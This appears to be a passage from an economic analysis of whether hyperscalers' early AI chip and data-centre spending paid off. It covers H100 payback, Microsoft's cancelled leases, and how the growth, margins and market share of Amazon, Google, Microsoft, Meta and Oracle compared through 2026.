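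Rent and utilisation affect a chip's earnings most. Renting it out by the hour instead of under contract raises three-year earnings by a quarter, even though customers pay for fewer hours. Leaving a contracted chip idle for an additional quarter of the time cuts earnings by a third. The cost of the building has little effect because it is spread over many years.

A chip that cost the same but started a year later missed the high rents of 2024 and had recovered only 58% of its price by the end of 2026. The companies spent far more in 2024 than in 2023, so most early chips were probably closer to this case. They still need a decent rent in 2027 to pay for themselves.

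### A sceptical version of the sum

Brightman (2026) is gloomier, concluding in *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?* that an H100's economic life is about three years. In *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, Tully (2026) cites figures from Brightman's article that show the chip making a profit of $36,000 in its second year and losing over $4,400 in its fourth.

Brightman's test requires the chip to earn more than its running costs. Each year he also subtracts a fifth of the purchase price and 8% of the chip's remaining value. The returns in Tully's article imply a purchase price of about $33,000, so these two charges come to roughly $7,600 in the fourth year. That year the chip still brought in about $3,200 more than it cost to run. The owner should keep using it, because switching it off would not recover the purchase price.

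By Brightman's own figures, the chip had earned back its price by the end of its second year. His early rents look too high, since his second-year profit would require renting the chip for over $8 an hour, and his later ones look too low. He has rents falling below $1 in early 2026, but says that price applied only to the open spot market. Most H100s are rented on contracts, and SemiAnalysis' usual range for contract rents never went below $1.45.

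Brightman's stronger point is about later spending, and it holds even if an H100 from 2023 earned a good return. If chips earn most of their money in three years, a company has to replace about a third of them every year to keep the same number. He calculates that only about $215 billion of the $650 billion in capital spending then forecast for 2026 would add to the stock of capital.

Zeoli also argues that rapid expansion temporarily raises reported profit margins. Rents are highest when a chip is new, but straight-line depreciation charges the same amount every year, so a company with mostly young chips reports a higher margin than it will when growth slows. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 29% of the chips' earnings when the stock of chips grows 75% a year and 40% when it stops growing. Part of the recent rise in cloud margins could therefore disappear even if every chip lasts six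 years. Charging more depreciation in the early years would remove most of the effect, and accounting rules allow it, but hyperscalers generally use the straight-line method.

### What rents cannot show

Most accelerators from the early period never had a market rent. Meta used its chips for its own products, as Microsoft and Google did with many of theirs. A chip may earn far more than $2.80 an hour ranking advertisements, or nothing serving free users. Large AI labs usually sign four- or five-year contracts at privately negotiated prices. Renewals are weak evidence when the two sides depend on each other. Cape Fear Advisors makes this point about CoreWeave, which got 67% of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft.

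Market rents also measure only the value of one more chip, so they can't be used to value a whole fleet. If Meta had offered its hundreds of thousands of GPUs for rent in 2025, rents would have fallen sharply.

Kshirsagar proposes that government-supported AI projects disclose realistic chip lives and replacement schedules. That would help with the accounting dispute but would not settle whether the chips earned back their cost. To settle that, each hyperscaler would have to report what each year's equipment purchases cost, how much of that equipment is still in use, and how many hours outside customers paid for and at what average price. It would also have to report what it charges its own product teams and how that compares with the price outsiders pay.

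## Whether building early paid

Even if an accelerator bought in 2023 earned back its price, its buyer may have gained little over a rival that waited. The executives said that building too little was riskier than building too much. If they were right, the companies that built early should have done better by late 2026 than those that started later or held back.

### The five companies side by side

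The table shows capex as a share of revenue, based on Wachter and Wachter's capex figures and each company's published revenue. The last column covers a single quarter and uses figures from Fitzgerald and from Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12% | 13% | 18% | 39% |
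| Alphabet | 11% | 15% | 23% | 40% |
| Microsoft | 12% | 18% | 23% | 49% |
| Meta | 27% | 24% | 36% | – |
| Oracle | 11% | 13% | 37% | – |

Microsoft moved first among the cloud companies, raising its spending by more than half in fiscal 2024, which began in July 2023. Alphabet and Amazon raised theirs at a similar rate about six months later. Microsoft's lead was probably larger than the table suggests, because its figures up to 2025 seem to leave out long leases. It planned to spend about $80 billion in fiscal 2025, which would have been 28% of its revenue. Its figure for the third quarter of 2026 includes such leases, and would be 41% of revenue without them.

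Meta spent the largest share in 2022 and 2024, but it had also done so before ChatGPT. Oracle cut its spending in fiscal 2024 and tripled it the following year.

The next table shows how each company built its data centres and how its cloud business has done. The market shares are Synergy Research Group estimates reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Most of the margins come from *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026).

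| | Data centres | AI chips | Cloud growth, third quarter of 2026 | Operating margin, 2025 to 2026 | Market share, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | mostly owned | Nvidia's and its own Trainium | 39% | 35% to 39% | 29% to 26% |
| Alphabet | mostly owned | its own TPUs, some Nvidia | 103% | 24% to 36% | 13% to 16% |
| Microsoft | owned, leased and rented from neoclouds | mostly Nvidia's, some of its own Maia | 48% | not published | 20% to 19% |
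| Meta | owned, with some part-owned sites to come | mostly Nvidia's | no cloud business | – | – |
| Oracle | mostly leased | mostly Nvidia's | 62% (June to August) | not published | 3% to 4% |

For about three years, Microsoft's early start seemed to help it grow faster than its rivals. Between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, Azure's revenue grew 2.4-fold, Google Cloud's 2.2-fold and AWS's 1.6-fold. Google then doubled its cloud revenue over the following year, bringing its four-year growth to 4.5-fold, compared with 3.6-fold for Azure and 2.2-fold for AWS. Azure also added the least in dollars that year. Its annualised revenue rose by $43 billion, compared with $52 billion at AWS and $62 billion at Google.

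Azure could grow 48% and still lose market share because the whole market grew 55%. Google's gain in share implies that its infrastructure business grew about 90%, less than the 103% it reported. The difference could come from rounding or from Google's sales of complete TPU systems and office software, which count as Google Cloud revenue.

### Microsoft's dropped leases

Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025, when it agreed to let OpenAI use rival providers but kept the right to make the first offer on any new capacity OpenAI needed. On its earnings call that month, Microsoft said its cloud was short of capacity.

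Three weeks later, the brokerage TD Cowen told clients that Microsoft had cancelled leases on "a couple of hundred megawatts" of American data centres, according to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). TD Cowen's report drew on enquiries among companies in the supply chain. It had also heard that Microsoft had let agreements for over a gigawatt on larger sites expire, withdrawn from several deals of about 100 megawatts each, and stopped turning preliminary agreements into leases.

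The analysts first guessed that Microsoft had more capacity coming than it needed, though they stressed that this was only their interpretation. After the weekend they offered another explanation, that OpenAI was moving to other suppliers, including Oracle, so total demand for data centres was about the same as before.

On 26 March, TD Cowen put the total at 2 gigawatts across the United States and Europe, including projects Microsoft had only postponed, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025). TD Cowen again concluded that Microsoft had too much capacity for the demand it then expected. Google had taken over some of the capacity abroad. Meta had also taken some, which DCD places in Europe and Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* places in the United States.

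Microsoft did not discuss the details but responded to both reports by saying that it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas", that it would still grow strongly in every region, and that its $80 billion plan was on track. Jordan Klein, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, called the February cancellations "business as usual" for a company of that size and pointed out that Microsoft had never signed many of the leases.

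Microsoft was soon looking for capacity elsewhere. In September 2025, less than six months after TD Cowen's second report, the neocloud Nebius announced a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft. In November another neocloud, IREN, announced one worth $9.7 billion. Between the two announcements, Millward reported that Microsoft's executives said demand still exceeded supply, although Satya Nadella was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft was taking on a data-centre project in Texas that OpenAI had not wanted.

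By July 2026 the shortage had become severe. On Microsoft's earnings call, Amy Hood said that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment" (Microsoft, 2026). Engineers had got more work out of existing chips and brought new ones into use sooner, and customers had bought the extra capacity within the quarter. Microsoft had added a gigawatt that quarter and expected to roughly double its total capacity in two years.

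In October Microsoft was still short of capacity. But it was the only one of the four largest spenders still generating cash, and Hood expected its free cash flow to stay positive through the fiscal year ending in June 2027, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

### What giving up a site cost

The payback sum for an H100 gives a rough idea of whether Microsoft should have kept the sites. A gigawatt can supply about 714,000 H100s and their supporting equipment. For each chip it could hold, an empty building costs about $2,300 a year. A chip that a customer rents earns its rent minus $4,000 in running costs, which include the building. Recovering the chip's $40,000 price over five years with a 10% return takes another $10,550 a year, and what is left is profit. If the company can buy the chips when customers appear, it should keep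 the site when

chance of needing it > cost of an empty building / (cost of an empty building + profit)

| | One-year rent, per hour | Yearly profit per chip | Keep the site if the chance of needing it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.95 | $1,700 | 58% |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $5,000 | 31% |

Microsoft's decision to drop the leases was reasonable on the prices it could see, because rents had by then been falling for two years. A planner who thought Microsoft had an even chance of needing a site was right to give it up at the rents of early 2025, but should have kept it at the rents of a year later.

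If Microsoft could have filled all 2 gigawatts at the March 2026 rent, giving them up cost it about $7 billion a year in profit, compared with operating income of over $155 billion in the year to June 2026. Renting chips from a neocloud at $2.35 an hour costs about a third more than owning them would have, at about $1.75 an hour.

These figures leave out customers who went to a rival and stayed, the loss the builders worried about most. They are also based on H100s at every site, although Microsoft would have filled most sites with newer chips.

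### A bold and a cautious reading

People who think building too little is the greater danger can point to the order of events. Microsoft led until it hesitated. It then had to turn to neoclouds and could not serve all its customers, while Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft had not wanted and doubled its cloud revenue. Microsoft lost a point of market share, worth about $6.7 billion a year. Its backlog also stopped growing, at $678 billion in June and $677 billion in September, while Google Cloud's rose from $514 billion to $561 billion.

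A more cautious view is that Microsoft gave up options it mostly did not need. At its pace in mid-2026, it could add 2 gigawatts of capacity in six months. Azure still grew 48%, and Microsoft's shares rose after its October results while Alphabet's and Amazon's fell. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) described a "widening financial divide" between Microsoft and rivals that were raising more money from investors. Microsoft had also let Oracle build for OpenAI, whose revenue stalled that autumn.

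The dropped leases had less effect than the bold reading suggests. Microsoft was short of capacity before TD Cowen's first report. Given the usual lead times, many of the larger sites would have opened only in 2027 or later, too late to help in 2025 or most of 2026. Amazon and Google also reported shortages in 2026, though no one had reported a similar retreat by either. AWS also lost more market share than Azure.

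Microsoft had more cash left than Amazon and Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026 because its software is so profitable. Its operating income was 50% of revenue, against 32% at Alphabet and 14% at Amazon. It spent at least as large a share of its revenue on capex as they did, and late deliveries held that spending down. The cautious reading therefore gives restraint too much credit for Microsoft's cash.

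Microsoft's lower forecasts don't show much restraint either. Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026) reported that in April the company planned to spend $190 billion in 2026. By October it planned to spend $170 billion. About $15 billion of the cut came from assuming longer lives for its buildings, which moved leases out of capital expenditure, and the other $5 billion came from late deliveries.

Microsoft probably lost some growth from late 2026 onwards by dropping the leases, but the loss is likely small for a company of its size. Its experience supports a narrower version of the builders' argument, for holding on to cheap options on land and power, but gives much less support for buying chips far ahead of demand. Hood made the same distinction in July 2026, when she repeated her 2024 argument that Microsoft could slow its chip purchases if demand weakened. Nadella added that everyone was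 reading a book called *1873*, after the year of a great railway panic, and that Microsoft had to "run an efficient railroad".

### Google and Amazon started later

Google's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first company to build wins. Alphabet's capital spending barely changed in 2023, and most of its increase came in 2025 and 2026. Google Cloud's growth rate then rose from 34% in the third quarter of 2025 to 63% in the first quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third.

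But Google was early in designing its own chips. It had been working on TPUs since before 2015, so by the time it raised its spending, they could do most of the work of Nvidia's chips. That saved Google much of Nvidia's profit margin and gave it a product to sell to other data centres. A rival could not have gained these advantages in 2023 by building more data centres.

Google still faced shortages after its late surge in building. In February 2026, Sundar Pichai said that computing capacity was probably the main thing keeping him up at night and that he expected to be short of it all year (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*). Google might have grown even faster if it had started sooner. The surge has also led to negative free cash flow and purchase commitments that will outlast this year's growth.

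Amazon started more slowly, and AWS grew more slowly than Azure or Google Cloud every year from 2023 to 2026. The three points of market share it lost in the last year are worth about $20 billion in yearly revenue. AWS would probably have lost some of that share anyway, because it was the largest cloud and newcomers such as CoreWeave and SpaceX were growing quickly.

AWS nevertheless has the highest published margin of any of the clouds, and its quarterly operating income rose 55% in a year to $17.8 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Andy Jassy believes AWS can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If it does, Amazon will have lost a few years of faster growth by starting slowly, but kept its place in the market. Its spending on the recovery has made its free cash flow negative.

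### Meta built for itself

Meta's shares fell 6% after its results in April 2026, which Techzine attributed partly to Meta having no cloud business through which to rent out its capacity. Meta could still recover the cost of its early chips by using them to rank posts and advertisements. If two-thirds of its $39 billion of capex in 2024 went on equipment that lasts five years, and the rest on buildings that last twenty, Meta would need about $5.9 billion a year to recover the cost, before any return. Its revenue rose by about $36 billion in 2025. If nearly all the extra revenue was profit, better ranking would have to account for about a sixth of that rise. That is plausible, but Meta does not publish how much of the rise came from better ranking.

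Meta has since made a larger bet, planning to spend roughly $140 billion in 2026, which on the same assumptions will cost it $21 billion a year. Much of the new capacity is for Muse, its latest family of models. Meta has told investors that Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and that it expects to make the models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Muse could then be profitable, but only once its revenue is "at scale". Meta's early purchases may well have paid, but they did not give it a lead in AI models. Llama 4 disappointed, and Meta had to start again with a new laboratory.

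### Oracle built late, on borrowed money

Oracle is a poor test of whether building early paid, because it hardly built early. It grew by taking on work that Microsoft had passed up. Microsoft had the right to make the first offer to supply OpenAI's new capacity, so it presumably chose not to supply what Oracle is now building.

Oracle's cloud revenue rose 62% to $11.6 billion in the quarter to August 2026, and its market share has grown from 3% to 4%. But its planned capital spending this fiscal year is one and a half times that quarter's annualized cloud revenue, and it has to raise much of the money from lenders and shareholders.

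Oracle's contract with OpenAI reportedly averages about $60 billion a year from 2027, which is more than Oracle's entire cloud business brings in now and more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion. If OpenAI pays in full, Oracle will have become one of the largest cloud providers without spending heavily before 2025. If OpenAI halves the contract, Oracle will have to find $30 billion a year from other customers while repaying its debts.

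### Limits of the comparison

Five companies are too few to separate the effect of timing from other influences. Among the four that sell cloud computing, growth matched early spending poorly. Microsoft spent the largest share of its revenue in 2024 but ranked third in growth two years later. Even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24, because there are 24 ways to rank four companies.

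The companies also differ in their chips, customers, size and profits from other businesses. Google Cloud could double more easily than AWS because it started at less than half the size. Microsoft had OpenAI as a customer from the beginning, which would have raised Azure's growth no matter when Microsoft built its data centres.

Growth is also a poor measure of success if a company pays too much for it. Microsoft does not publish a margin for Azure, but the gross margin of its wider cloud business, which includes office software, fell to 65% in mid-2026, partly because of spending on AI.

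Early builders also bought accelerators when they were scarcest, but they collected the highest rents, which partly offset the high prices. In the payback calculation for one-year contracts, an H100 that entered service in January 2025 would have paid for itself as quickly as one that entered service a year earlier if it had cost $36,000 instead of $40,000. A company that waited a year therefore needed only a 10% discount, or a newer chip that did 10% more work for the same money. Buying chips early gave companies little lasting advantage unless it brought in customers who stayed.

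### Results to watch for

Microsoft's market share will be the best evidence on whether customers who could not get capacity come back. Microsoft expects much of its new capacity to open by the summer of 2027, so its October 2027 results should show the effect. If Azure is no longer short of capacity and Microsoft's share is back above 20%, the shortage mostly delayed its sales. If its share is still 19% or lower, those customers probably left for good, and the builders were right that a shortage costs far more than lost rent.

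AWS growth of 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Jassy predicts, with a margin still near today's 39%, would also support the view that the spending was prudent. AWS's annual sales rate would then reach about $360 billion by late 2028. Annual growth of 20%, together with a large cut to Oracle's contract with OpenAI, would support the sceptics. So would free cash flow that was still negative in 2029, when S&P Global Ratings expects it to recover.

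If the race view is right, the companies' spending should largely cancel out. By the end of 2028, the three big clouds would have roughly their 2025 market shares, and their margins would have fallen well below today's as new capacity opened, even though customers were using nearly all of it.

The productive-bubble view is right only if someone loses money and someone else benefits. Oracle and the neoclouds are the most likely to lose money because of their debts. If some of them sold sites for much less than they cost to build by 2030, and the new owners rented out computing at prices the original builders could not have afforded to charge, the public would gain from the bust. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google bought the sites and kept prices the same, most of the gain would go to their shareholders.
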